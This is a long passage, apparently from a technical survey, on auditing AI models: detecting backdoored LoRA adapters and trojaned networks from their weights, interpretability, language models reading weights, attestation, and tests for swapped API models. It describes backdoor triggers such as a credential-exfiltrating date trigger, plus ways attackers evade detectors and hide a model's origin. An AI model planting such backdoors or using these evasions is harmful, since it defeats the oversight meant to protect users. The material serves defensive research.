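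Unfamiliar architectures are a harder problem. If a base model's matrices have different dimensions, the PEFTGuard network can't accept them as input, and the auditor has to train a new one. The spectral detector can handle different dimensions but still needs recalibrating. In the revised version of *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, the detector keeps the four attention matrices separate. It achieved its perfect results on Llama, Qwen and Gemma only after calibration on labelled adapters for each family. The most informative statistic differed between families. In a comparison of 2,104 adapters, the base model influenced an adapter's statistics more than poisoning did. The detector also examines only one layer, so it would miss a backdoor that lies entirely in other layers.

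Lelle shows how quickly a simple statistic can stop working. The adapters teach a model to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. Lelle poisoned some of them to label any prompt harmless if it begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". The statistic measures how unevenly the weight change ΔW is distributed across an adapter. It is the standard deviation of the size of ΔW in each matrix, after adjusting for the matrix's dimensions.

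On 34 adapters for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, this statistic perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones. On a 7-billion-weight Qwen model of the same generation, its AUROC fell to 0.65, and no related statistic did better than 0.70. The 0.65 figure is rough because the comparison included only four clean adapters, but it is well below a perfect score of 1. The random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, affected the statistic more than the amount of poison did.

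On a small Llama model, the same statistic reached only 0.56. The average size of the change separated the groups perfectly there, but Lelle had only six adapters to test it on. With so few, any one statistic has at least a one-in-twenty chance of doing this by luck, and Lelle tried several.

A threshold can fail even when the statistic separates poisoned adapters from clean ones. Lelle's statistic separated them at ranks 8, 16 and 32, but the threshold for rank 16 caught none of the poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A hub can easily fix this by keeping a threshold for each rank, since the files that come with an adapter include its rank. The effect of the seed is more worrying, because no configuration file contains the information an auditor would need to correct for it.

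Sun and colleagues' results at 7 and 13 billion weights suggest that weight screening can work on larger models, despite the decline at 7 billion. Their classifiers used far more information about each adapter and trained on more clean examples. A hub would probably need to do the same for every popular base model, and to collect new training data whenever a new type of attack appears.

### Comparing a suspect with a harmless twin

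An auditor can compare a suspect with a single harmless model trained in the same way, rather than with a large collection, and check whether the suspect's weights moved further. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SilentCall* on models that act as software agents. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, to send the user's credentials to an attacker when the system date is in 2026. The poisoned training set contained ordinary conversations plus a second copy of each, with the date changed and the malicious command added. They trained the harmless version in the same way, but only on the ordinary conversations.

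The test measures drift with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If F(x) is the share of a matrix's weights that are no greater than x, then

D = max |F_suspect(x) − F_base(x)|,

where the maximum is over all values of x. Suppose 30% of the base model's weights in some matrix are below −0.01, compared with 34% of the suspect's. If the gap is no larger at any other value, D is 0.04. The auditor computes D for each matrix, using a random sample of 100,000 weights, and the largest D is the model's score.

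D does not depend on where each weight is in a matrix. Shuffling all the weights within a matrix would ruin the model but leave D for the whole matrix at zero. D is therefore a fairly blunt measure of change, and it has no direct connection to backdoors. All fine-tuning changes the weights, so the auditor has to look at the ratio of the suspect's score to the twin's.

For the 4-billion-weight model, the largest D was 0.0067 in the poisoned version and 0.0030 in the twin, a ratio of 2.20. For the 8-billion-weight model, the values were 0.0410 and 0.0280, a ratio of 1.46. But the poisoned models were trained on about twice as much data for about twice as many steps, which could explain some of the extra drift. When Pallakonda and colleagues compared the models after the same number of steps, the ratios fell to 1.95 and 1.25.

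The suggested rule is to flag a model when the ratio exceeds 1.3, so the larger model would pass in the fairer comparison. A second check, which compares activations on 500 ordinary prompts, flagged the larger model but not the smaller one. However, this check requires running the model, which a hub is trying to avoid.

The thresholds depend on one harmless run for each model size. A harmless run with a different seed might drift noticeably more or less, and Lelle's results at 7 billion weights give some reason to expect this. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds apply only to this recipe. Adding a stage of reinforcement learning to the attack barely changed the drift, but they didn't test other model families, triggers or malicious commands.

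This test is hard to use on a hub mainly because the auditor needs to know the training recipe. Drift depends on the learning rate, the number of steps, the adapter's rank and the data. If the auditor trains the twin too gently, it will drift too little and a clean model will look suspicious, while training it too aggressively will make a poisoned model look normal. The auditor would have to get the true recipe from the uploader, who is the person under suspicion. An attacker could claim to have trained for longer than they did so that a poisoned model passes.

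Pallakonda and colleagues point out that a model's published description can misstate its training recipe, and they haven't tested how much mismatch the audit tolerates. Their twin also learned from the clean part of the suspect's own training data, which a hub would rarely have. Checking a single file takes only roughly two hours on one high-end graphics processor, but checking 100,000 uploads would take about 200,000 hours. The test seems better suited to a provider that wants to check a contractor's fine-tuning and can demand the recipe and the data.

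### Attackers who know about the screen

PEFTGuard is the only detector described so far in this section whose developers tested it against attackers who knew about it. Sun and colleagues first added random noise to the backdoored adapters. This never fooled the classifier, even when the noise was enough to damage the model. They then assumed a much stronger attacker, who trains a copy of the classifier on the same data and adjusts the adapter's weights until the copy labels the adapter clean.

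The most aggressive adjustments evaded PEFTGuard every time, but in one such attack the backdoor's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 46%. Sun and colleagues conclude that evasion has a considerable downside for the attacker.

Their milder attacks make this conclusion look too optimistic. With moderate adjustments, 65% of the adapters got past the classifier, the backdoors still worked 79% of the time on average, and the models' ordinary accuracy didn't fall. With the gentlest version of the same attack, 21% got through and the backdoors worked 97.5% of the time. An attacker needs an adapter that passes and still has a working backdoor, and these averages don't show how often both happened in the same adapter. But one such adapter is enough, so an attacker could make a dozen, check them against their own copy of the classifier, and upload the best. Training a copy is realistic because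 Sun and colleagues have published their collection of adapters.

The spectral detector's developers suggest that an attacker who knew about it could train the adapter to spread its change over more directions. They expect this to weaken the backdoor, but Khilar's evasive backdoors all kept working. Lelle varied the base model, the rank and the trigger, but not whether the attacker knew about the statistic. Pallakonda and colleagues' reinforcement learning stage rewarded reliable attacks and did nothing to reduce drift.

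### What the TrojAI contests found

The longest test of such methods is TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Starting in 2020, research teams competed in repeated rounds to detect backdoors, which the programme calls trojans. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because organisations, like hubs, often get models from third parties and can't inspect the training data.

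The evaluation teams planted trojans in image classifiers, language models and reinforcement learning agents, and hid the test models from the competing teams. This made the test stricter than those in the adapter studies, where the same people made both the attacks and the detector.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, concludes that weight analysis is fast, needs little compute, and works best on smaller models when the auditor has a reference set. On large, complex architectures, its effectiveness "degrades significantly" because the trojan's trace becomes statistically insignificant. Detectors also often fail when moved between domains, such as from images to language, and adapting them took the teams a lot of work. The executive summary gives no results for attackers who knew which detector they had to beat.

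Trigger inversion arguably did best in the contests, especially as the models grew larger. It works backwards to find an input that sets off the trojan, which requires running the model and a great deal of computation. A hub couldn't do this for every upload, but it might use a weight screen to choose which files to test this way. That would help only with trojans that the screen detects.

These conclusions are much less encouraging than the near-perfect scores on LoRA adapters, including some for models with billions of weights. This is probably partly because an adapter contains only the change to the weights, whereas a trojan in a complete model is a small disturbance among everything else the model has learned. The adapter studies also used narrow training tasks and a few known types of attack. Reese and colleagues regard detecting trojans in large language models as an unsolved problem,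 partly because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation instead of a particular word.

Researchers have found that models can develop "natural trojans" when nobody has tampered with them. For example, a classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much as they would a planted trigger. If a model hub found such a weakness, it would have good reason to warn users about the file, but it couldn't conclude that the uploader had done anything wrong.

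## Reading what a network computes from its weights

A screen can show that a file is unusual, but someone deciding whether to ban it usually wants to know what it does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour through the computations inside it. If they succeeded completely, an auditor could find a backdoor in the weights and write it down as a rule, including what triggers it. Researchers have come close to this for some very small networks. In large models they can describe many of the parts, though they disagree about how much the descriptions are worth.

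### Describing a network neuron by neuron

A neuron is one unit in a feed-forward block. In many current models it has three lists of weights, g, u and d. The first two determine how it responds to x, the list of numbers arriving at the block:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x).

Here g·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The block then adds a times d to the numbers it passes on. If g·x is 2, SiLU gives about 1.76, so the activation a is about 5.3 when u·x is 3 and about −5.3 when u·x is −3. Researchers call these two cases the neuron's positive and negative poles, and they change the model's later computation in opposite directions.

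If every neuron had one clear job, an auditor with the model file could list the jobs and trace how the neurons connect. Most researchers came to doubt that neurons work this way, because many respond to seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation, superposition, is that a network must represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. The usual remedy is to train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as a larger set of simpler features. An auditor who relies on these features is studying an approximation of the original model.

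Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that this detour is mostly unnecessary. Goodfire is one of the firms OpenAI has taken on as embedded evaluators. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. They do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

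Cammarata helped establish the older view, partly through a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Other neurons seem to acquire related functions during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

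In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Comparing that with 90% is misleading because the models differ. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata re-examined 500 randomly chosen neurons from GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. This comparison is fairer because the model is the same, so most of the improvement must come from better tools or a looser standard.

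Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the overall picture, and he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations the investigator includes. His "Titanic" neuron, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it could be counted as having one meaning or three.

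People can find a common theme in almost any list, so a better test of a neuron's description is whether it predicts anything new. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a passage about Colorado rarely looks like random text. In a harder test, the language model estimated the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the neuron was switched off and these estimates were used in its place, they repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. That is a good result for a short English description, but the description still leaves a lot out, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated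 meanings.

They also found that the model depends mainly on its strongest activations. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% in the blocks they studied raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An auditor may therefore have much more to read in a larger model, even if it needs a smaller share of its neurons.

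Averages of this kind are also a poor guide to backdoors. A backdoor hardly affects the loss on ordinary text, so switching off the neurons responsible for it might not affect the loss either. In a model with a million poles, 2% to 4% is 20,000 to 40,000 poles that nobody understands. Because the descriptions come from running the model on text, they miss triggers that don't appear in that text, as WeightWatch's conversation summaries do.

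Nanda's other objection, reported by Hindustan Times, is that neurons act in combination. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Even if every neuron's description were right, an auditor would still have to understand the combinations, and there are vastly more of those than there are neurons.

Work from outside Goodfire supports the more modest claim that neurons are a reasonable place to start. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined 13 transcoders, which are learned substitutes for feed-forward blocks. In late layers, nearly half of the features active at any time were just neurons of the original model.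 The rest varied with the random seed used to train the transcoder, but many represented interpretable concepts that no single neuron did.

### Splitting the weights by use

Attention blocks have no neurons of this kind, so describing neurons leaves out a large part of a language model. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weight matrices into simple components, W = C₁ + C₂ + …, that add up to the original weights. The goal is a split in which only a few components matter for any one input, so that removing the others barely changes the output.

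Suppose a matrix has the rows (3, 2) and (0, 2), and the layer only ever receives the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The matrix could be split into one component with the rows (3, 0) and (0, 0) and another with the rows (0, 2) and (0, 2), so that each input uses only one component. SVD would give two components that each respond to both inputs, and an auditor would find it harder to say what either was for.

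Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, points out that VPD, a Goodfire method of this type, found fewer active components than neurons in feed-forward blocks. If the network were packing extra concepts into its neurons, one would expect more components than neurons. Linsefors still expects such packing in the list of numbers that passes between layers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* reports that Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects parameter decomposition to be useful mainly for attention, as one of several tools.

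An investigator can find the components from the weights but has to run the model to learn which inputs use them. A component that serves only a backdoor would therefore usually look unused, though an auditor might wonder why it is there.

### Language models that read weights

People take a long time to work out what each part of a network does, which is a reason to give the job to a language model. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read the raw weights of small networks and name the game each one had learned to play. The model could also write weights, and in a single reply, without tools, it produced a network of 20,486 weights that scored 517 at a version of the arcade game Breakout.

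Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the work in a three-day sprint at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reported in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They showed Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of the four game-playing networks from the MIT report, three times each. Each model named the right game all 12 times. As a control, the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, which keeps the same numbers but destroys their arrangement. Both models then did no better than chance, so their earlier answers must have come from the arrangement of the weights.

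Goworek and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 and Astra, separately, to translate a Breakout network that Astra had written into Python code. Both models had the weights, the architecture and the rules of the game. They could analyse the weights with code, but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The two models also gave the same explanation of how the network works. It ignores the bricks and uses two units to track the ball's direction, four to predict the column where the ball will land, and the second layer to move the paddle there.

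This is close to what an auditor would want, but the network was unusually easy to read. Astra had in effect designed a program and written it out as weights, and only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero. Many of those had values in the hundreds, which makes a unit behave like an on/off switch. A network trained in the normal way for the same task has almost no zeros, and half of its weights are smaller than 0.08 in magnitude, and nobody in the replication turned a network like that into code.

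Reading trained networks turned out to be shallower. Each game takes place on a 10×10 grid, and every weight in the first layer belongs to a known square and a known kind of object, such as a reward or an obstacle. Weights for squares where an object never appeared keep their small starting values. A person looking at a simple heatmap of the first layer can therefore see much of what Astra sees, including Breakout's paddle along the bottom row.

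To test whether Astra could identify more than this layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the MIT report. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles appear in nine holes and the player hits them by choosing the action "do nothing". Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. An earlier version of the network had learned to use only six holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But it described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, and mistook the whacking action for one that the player avoids. In another game, it never identified the spaceship as the source of the bullets. An auditor would need to know how a system acts on objects, because harm usually depends much more on that than on where the objects are.

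### Finding a poisoned model without running it

The MIT report suggested that such models might one day audit others without running them, but its evidence on language models was limited. Goworek and colleagues cite a critic, Matthew Honnibal, who points out that every language-model experiment in the report let Astra use Python. In one of those experiments, described by Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Astra couldn't tell from the weights which of two copies of a model with 270 million weights had learned to agree with its user.

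Goworek and colleagues ran a stricter test. They trained pairs of language models with 190 million weights each, one clean and one poisoned to produce gibberish after a particular keyword. They told the auditing model that one of the two was poisoned. It could open the weights as text files but couldn't run code.

| What Astra had to pick out | Correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 5 |
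| A model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 5 |
| An adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam, next to a harmless one | 23 of 32 | 16 |
| An adapter with a backdoor, next to a harmless one (two reasoning settings) | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 | 16 |

Guessing by coin toss would get at least 7 out of 10 right about 17% of the time, so the second result is weak evidence. The 23 out of 32 is harder to attribute to luck, because guessing would do at least that well only about 1% of the time. However, all 32 trials used the same four adapters, and Astra may have noticed something peculiar to those four.

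Even where it scored perfectly, Astra probably misidentified the trigger. In every run, it pointed to a few special tokens that rarely occur in normal text. In the clean model, training seemed to have left the weights for these tokens at their random starting values, whereas in the other model it had clearly altered them. Astra concluded that the tokens were the trigger, but the changes probably came from the attack's output, which is gibberish that can include any token in the vocabulary. For the model poisoned afterwards, Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that someone had trained it to stop early.

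Astra never found a trigger or correctly described a malicious behaviour in these tests. Khilar recovered triggers by running calculations on the weights, so access to code might help Astra considerably. The tests were also easier than a real audit in one respect, because Astra always knew that exactly one of two files was bad. A hub has only one file, which may be clean, and these tests don't measure how often Astra would accuse a clean model.

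Goworek and colleagues call their results preliminary. Most come from one to five runs, and Astra and Opus 5.5, the two models under study, wrote most of the code.

### Clinical networks with known flaws

Nusrat and Nusrat did include clean models. Their networks, which have between 433 and 4,801 weights, send each request for a radiotherapy plan either to automated planning or to a physicist. Four written rules determine the correct choice. For example, a request must go to a physicist if its limit on the spinal cord dose is lower than can be achieved for that patient.

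The test used 18 networks of the smallest size, each trained to have a known flaw. In 12, one rule had applied during training only when another rule did too, so the network learned to ignore the first rule. Three had learned an outdated limit for the spinal cord, wrong by 3 gray (the unit of radiation dose). The last three had a hidden trigger. They were trained to wrongly approve requests that name a missing structure when the tumour volume fell within a narrow range. Claude Opus 5.5 received the rules and the weights, without data or tools, and had to describe any flaw and repair it.

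It named the broken rule in 16 of the 18, including all 15 without a trigger, and found one of the three triggers. It repaired all 16 by changing a median of three weights. In 14 cases the repair didn't spoil any decision that had been correct in about 420,000 test requests. (Some repairs used weights so large that they overflowed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common way to run networks faster, and most of these networks then sent every request to automated planning. Anyone who edits weights should test the result in the format in which it will run.)

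The outdated limit shows how this kind of reading works. One unit in the first layer compares the lowest achievable dose with the requested limit. If b is the unit's bias, a constant added to its input, and w is its weight on the achievable dose, the unit switches on when the requested limit is more than −10b/w gray below the achievable dose. The factor of 10 converts the inputs from tens of gray to gray. With w = 1 and b = −0.26, the unit would stay off for any shortfall below 2.6 gray. This threshold was between 2.5 and 2.7 gray in the three flawed networks and at most 0.03 in the others. Opus 5.5 worked this out from the weights, but a one-line formula that Nusrat and Nusrat chose knowing what the flaw was gave the same result. Another simple statistic identified every ignored rule. The language model contributed by choosing a suitable check without knowing what kind of flaw to expect.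 Ordinary black-box testing found the same ignored rules and the same wrong limit in less time.

Opus 5.5 had more trouble with the five healthy networks. It cleared two unprompted. It cleared a third network only when forced to answer after its time ran out, and called that verdict tentative. On a fourth it reported a flaw that didn't exist, and its attempted repair made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It never reached a verdict on the fifth. Nusrat and Nusrat consider these results more important than the detection rate, and for approval decisions they are surely right. An auditor can establish a flaw by finding one bad unit, but to clear a network it has to rule out every flaw, including those that involve many units at once.

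### Proving a bound from the weights

A mathematical proof can cover every input. For a network with 433 weights and rules written as code, Nusrat and Nusrat expect that existing verification software could either prove that the network follows the rules or find a request on which it breaks them. The computation this software needs grows quickly with the size of the network.

Compact proofs aim to reduce the computation needed to prove how well a network performs by using an understanding of how it works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced them in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers with a single attention layer that had learned to output the largest of a few numbers. With four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running the model on all of them is feasible and would prove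 its exact accuracy, but each extra number multiplies the count of possible inputs by 64.

A compact proof covers many inputs at once. Suppose the weights show that, for every input in a group, the largest number gives the correct answer a lead of at least 5 points over any other answer. If the remaining numbers can reduce that lead by at most 3, we know the model is right on every input in the group without running it. If they could reduce it by 6, the proof has to count the whole group as possible errors, even though the model may get most of them right. Adding up the inputs in the groups that pass gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

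Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs tended to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave better guarantees. The guarantee is therefore a useful check on an explanation, because one that merely sounds plausible won't support a short proof with a good guarantee.

The main obstacle is the part of the weights that the explanation leaves out. A proof must cover the worst effect this part could have, even though in practice it may behave like harmless noise. In a deep network, the worst-case error from one layer feeds into the next. If that error doubled at every layer, 60 layers would multiply it by about 10¹⁸, and the guaranteed minimum would be worthless. An auditor would also need an exact definition of a correct answer. This is easy when the task is to find the largest number, but nobody has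 a formula for a harmless reply to an arbitrary question.

### The distance to a frontier model

A model with a trillion weights is about 50 million times the size of the Breakout network that Astra and Opus 5.5 turned into code, over 200 million times the size of the largest clinical network, and about 5,000 times the size of each of the language models in the poisoning test. Reading every weight was already impossible in the poisoning test. When Goworek and colleagues gave that test to a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, some runs reached the 300-turn limit after about 10 million tokens of input. Even at one token per number, 10 million tokens would cover less than 3% of the 380 million weights in the two files.

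Cammarata reports similar descriptions of neurons in much larger models, including ones with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3. But describing one neuron does not explain what the whole model will do. The studies that produced such an explanation, or a guarantee, used networks with thousands of weights and a task that fits in a few lines of code.

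## Checking which model this is and where it came from

An auditor's finding covers one set of weights, so anyone who relies on it has to check that the model they are using has those weights. Someone who has the model file can check this exactly. A customer who rents the model over the internet sees only its answers, so they can usually just estimate the probability that the weights match.

### Hashes and signatures

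A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If an auditor publishes the hash of the checkpoint they examined, anyone with a copy can compute its hash and check whether the two match.

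A model usually consists of several files, and someone could change its behaviour by editing the configuration or the tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) without touching the weights. The signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) therefore lists the hash of every file and covers the whole list with one digital signature. Signing requires a private key, but anyone can check the signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced software that lets users verify a model against the identity of its claimed signer. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a public log of signing events, which would help a provider notice if somebody signed a model in its name.

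A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show that the model is sound, because an attacker can sign a backdoored adapter. Saving the same weights in another file format changes their hash, and so does storing them with fewer bits, so a mismatch doesn't show whether someone has planted a new backdoor or only converted the files.

### Attestation of the loaded weights

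The hash of a file on disk doesn't show which file a server is using to answer questions. Hardware attestation can, with the help of a trusted execution environment, an isolated zone in a processor that the machine's operator can't secretly alter. The hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded into the zone, and that software can hash the weights before using them. The user then compares the result with the hash in the audit report. (An auditor could also use such a zone to work on weights without being able to copy them.)

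Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured how much the protection slows a server running a Llama model with 8 billion weights on one Nvidia H100 processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected server produced 943 tokens per second instead of 971, under 3% fewer, though the first token took 16% longer to arrive. With a single request, it was about 15% slower.

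Cai and colleagues consider this the most robust defence against a provider who swaps models, but it requires the provider's cooperation, because the provider must have suitable hardware and offer attestation. The serving software should be open source, so that outsiders know what the measurement represents, and someone must publish the hash of the correct weights. Users must also trust the chip's manufacturer and know that their requests reach the attested machine.

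### Testing a model behind an API

Without attestation, a customer has to infer from the answers which model produced them. The answers arrive through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send requests to the provider's. A dishonest provider can save money by routing some requests to a cheaper model.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found signs that this happens. They studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of well-known models, and identified 17 whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints (each one model at one reseller) from three of these services, using a fingerprinting tool that compares answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 matched the wrong model. At two resellers, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight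 model.

On endpoints that Zhang and colleagues built themselves, the tool had a false positive rate of 3% and a miss rate of 5%. An alternative, which tests whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution, had a false positive rate of 4.67% and a miss rate of 18.67%. Zhang and colleagues stress that a match supports a claim about a model's identity but doesn't prove it. Some of the 11 failures look doubtful. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 mini matched the full GPT-5, but a reseller has little reason to substitute a more expensive model.

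An endpoint can pass the fingerprint test and still perform much worse than the official model. All three endpoints sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash passed, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official version. They may have been running the model in a different configuration or running a close substitute. Either way, an audit of the official model would be a poor guide to what these customers received.

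The main difficulty is detecting close substitutes. Classifiers that identify which model wrote a text can be about 98% accurate when the models are different, but Cai and colleagues found that accuracy fell to near 50%, the same as guessing, for a model and its quantized copy. The distribution test did no better than chance when the provider used a substitute model for 20% of the answers. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

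Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tackle partial swaps with ordinary user prompts, which are harder to recognise. The auditor runs the claimed model on each returned answer and computes how surprising every token is, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If sₜ is the surprise at token t, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance the model predicts for it, the answer's score is

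z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Suppose the surprises should add up to 100, with a standard deviation of 10. If they add up to 135, z is 3.5, and another model may have written the answer.

Honest providers also change the output, for example by adjusting the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens. Such changes tend to shift every answer, whereas a partial swap produces a few odd ones. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch are centred on zero, then counts the answers with z above 3. The threshold for this count comes from running the claimed model locally in 16 to 19 plausible configurations. For long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, it was 5 out of 200, so the auditor would flag the provider at six.

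Across 26 real endpoints that appeared honest, the false positive rate never exceeded 6.9%. To measure detection, Mei and colleagues mixed answers from other models into those of the claimed one. With 200 requests and 10% of the answers swapped, they detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The table shows how much detection depends on the substitute model for long answers from an endpoint that claims to serve Qwen3.8-27B.

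| Substitute model | 5% of answers swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are for nominally the same model, so the difference presumably comes from how each provider runs it. Doubling the number of requests didn't improve detection in the last row. A provider who found such a configuration could swap a quarter of its traffic with little risk that this test would catch it.

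The test also mostly passes compressed copies. It flagged endpoints that openly serve a 4-bit version of the Qwen model in at most 0.3% of audits. Mei and colleagues partly intended this, because they count some low-precision copies as legitimate, but an auditor whose finding depends on the exact weights may disagree. When an endpoint added its own hidden instructions to every request, the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, even though the underlying model may well have been the right one.

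Older tests did worse in this comparison. When Mei and colleagues calibrated the distribution test and the method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) on the same range of honest configurations, neither detected a 10% swap in the main settings. They adapted both methods themselves, and other versions might do better. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) points out that most methods also give only a yes-or-no verdict, with no estimate of the share of requests that went to another model.

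API-TAIL costs less than $0.16 in API charges per audit, but the auditor needs the claimed model's weights. For closed models, an auditor can instead compare the suspect endpoint with the official one. *KBF* (2026) does this by comparing the limits of each model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms on 16 controls, but with so few controls, its false positive rate could still be substantial.

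Grey-box access makes this check easier. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly requests a single token with its log probability and can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. A customer could use it to learn that something has changed since an audit, but not what. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that an endpoint's serving configuration can drift continuously while the provider considers the model unchanged, so a test this sensitive may flag changes often. Providers can also withhold log probabilities, as four of the 11 that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 did.

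With more cooperation, a verifier can repeat the provider's computation. *DiFR* (2025) compares the returned tokens with those of a trusted copy of the model that uses the same random seed. Within 300 tokens, it distinguished 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly (an AUROC above 0.999). Text classifiers and API-TAIL tend to miss 4-bit copies.

### Testing whether two models share an origin

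Fine-tuning a model changes its hash, even though the new weights are derived from the old ones. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect this relationship from the two sets of weights. The null hypothesis is that the two models were trained from separately drawn random starting weights.

The test uses the fact that reordering the neurons in a feed-forward block, along with their weights, doesn't change what the block computes. Random initial weights make every order equally likely, so neuron 5 in one model has no special resemblance to neuron 5 in an unrelated model. Fine-tuning keeps the neurons in the same order. The auditor pairs each neuron in one model with a similar neuron in the other and measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. With four neurons there are 24 possible orders, so two unrelated models would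 line up perfectly about 4% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each block, so a perfect match by chance is practically impossible.

The p-value is the probability that two independent models would match at least this well, not the probability that the models are independent. If a hub compared an upload with 1,000 unrelated models, it should expect about ten p-values below 0.01. This hardly matters in practice because the p-values for related models are so small. Among 210 pairs of models with the Llama 7B architecture, Zhu and colleagues correctly identified all 69 related pairs, and many of the p-values were below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

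One of these related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number originally used to train its ancestor. The test's p-values are valid whatever data the models were trained on. When Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same dataset from different random initial weights, they found no sign of a relationship with the test. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was not independent of Llama 2 70B.

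Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the model's neurons, which doesn't change its answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version, which relies on the fact that a shuffle has to move a neuron's two lists of input weights, g and u, together. The auditor runs both models on some text, matches neurons between the models once by their responses through g and once by their responses through u, and checks whether the two pairings agree. In related models, both pairings recover the same shuffle.

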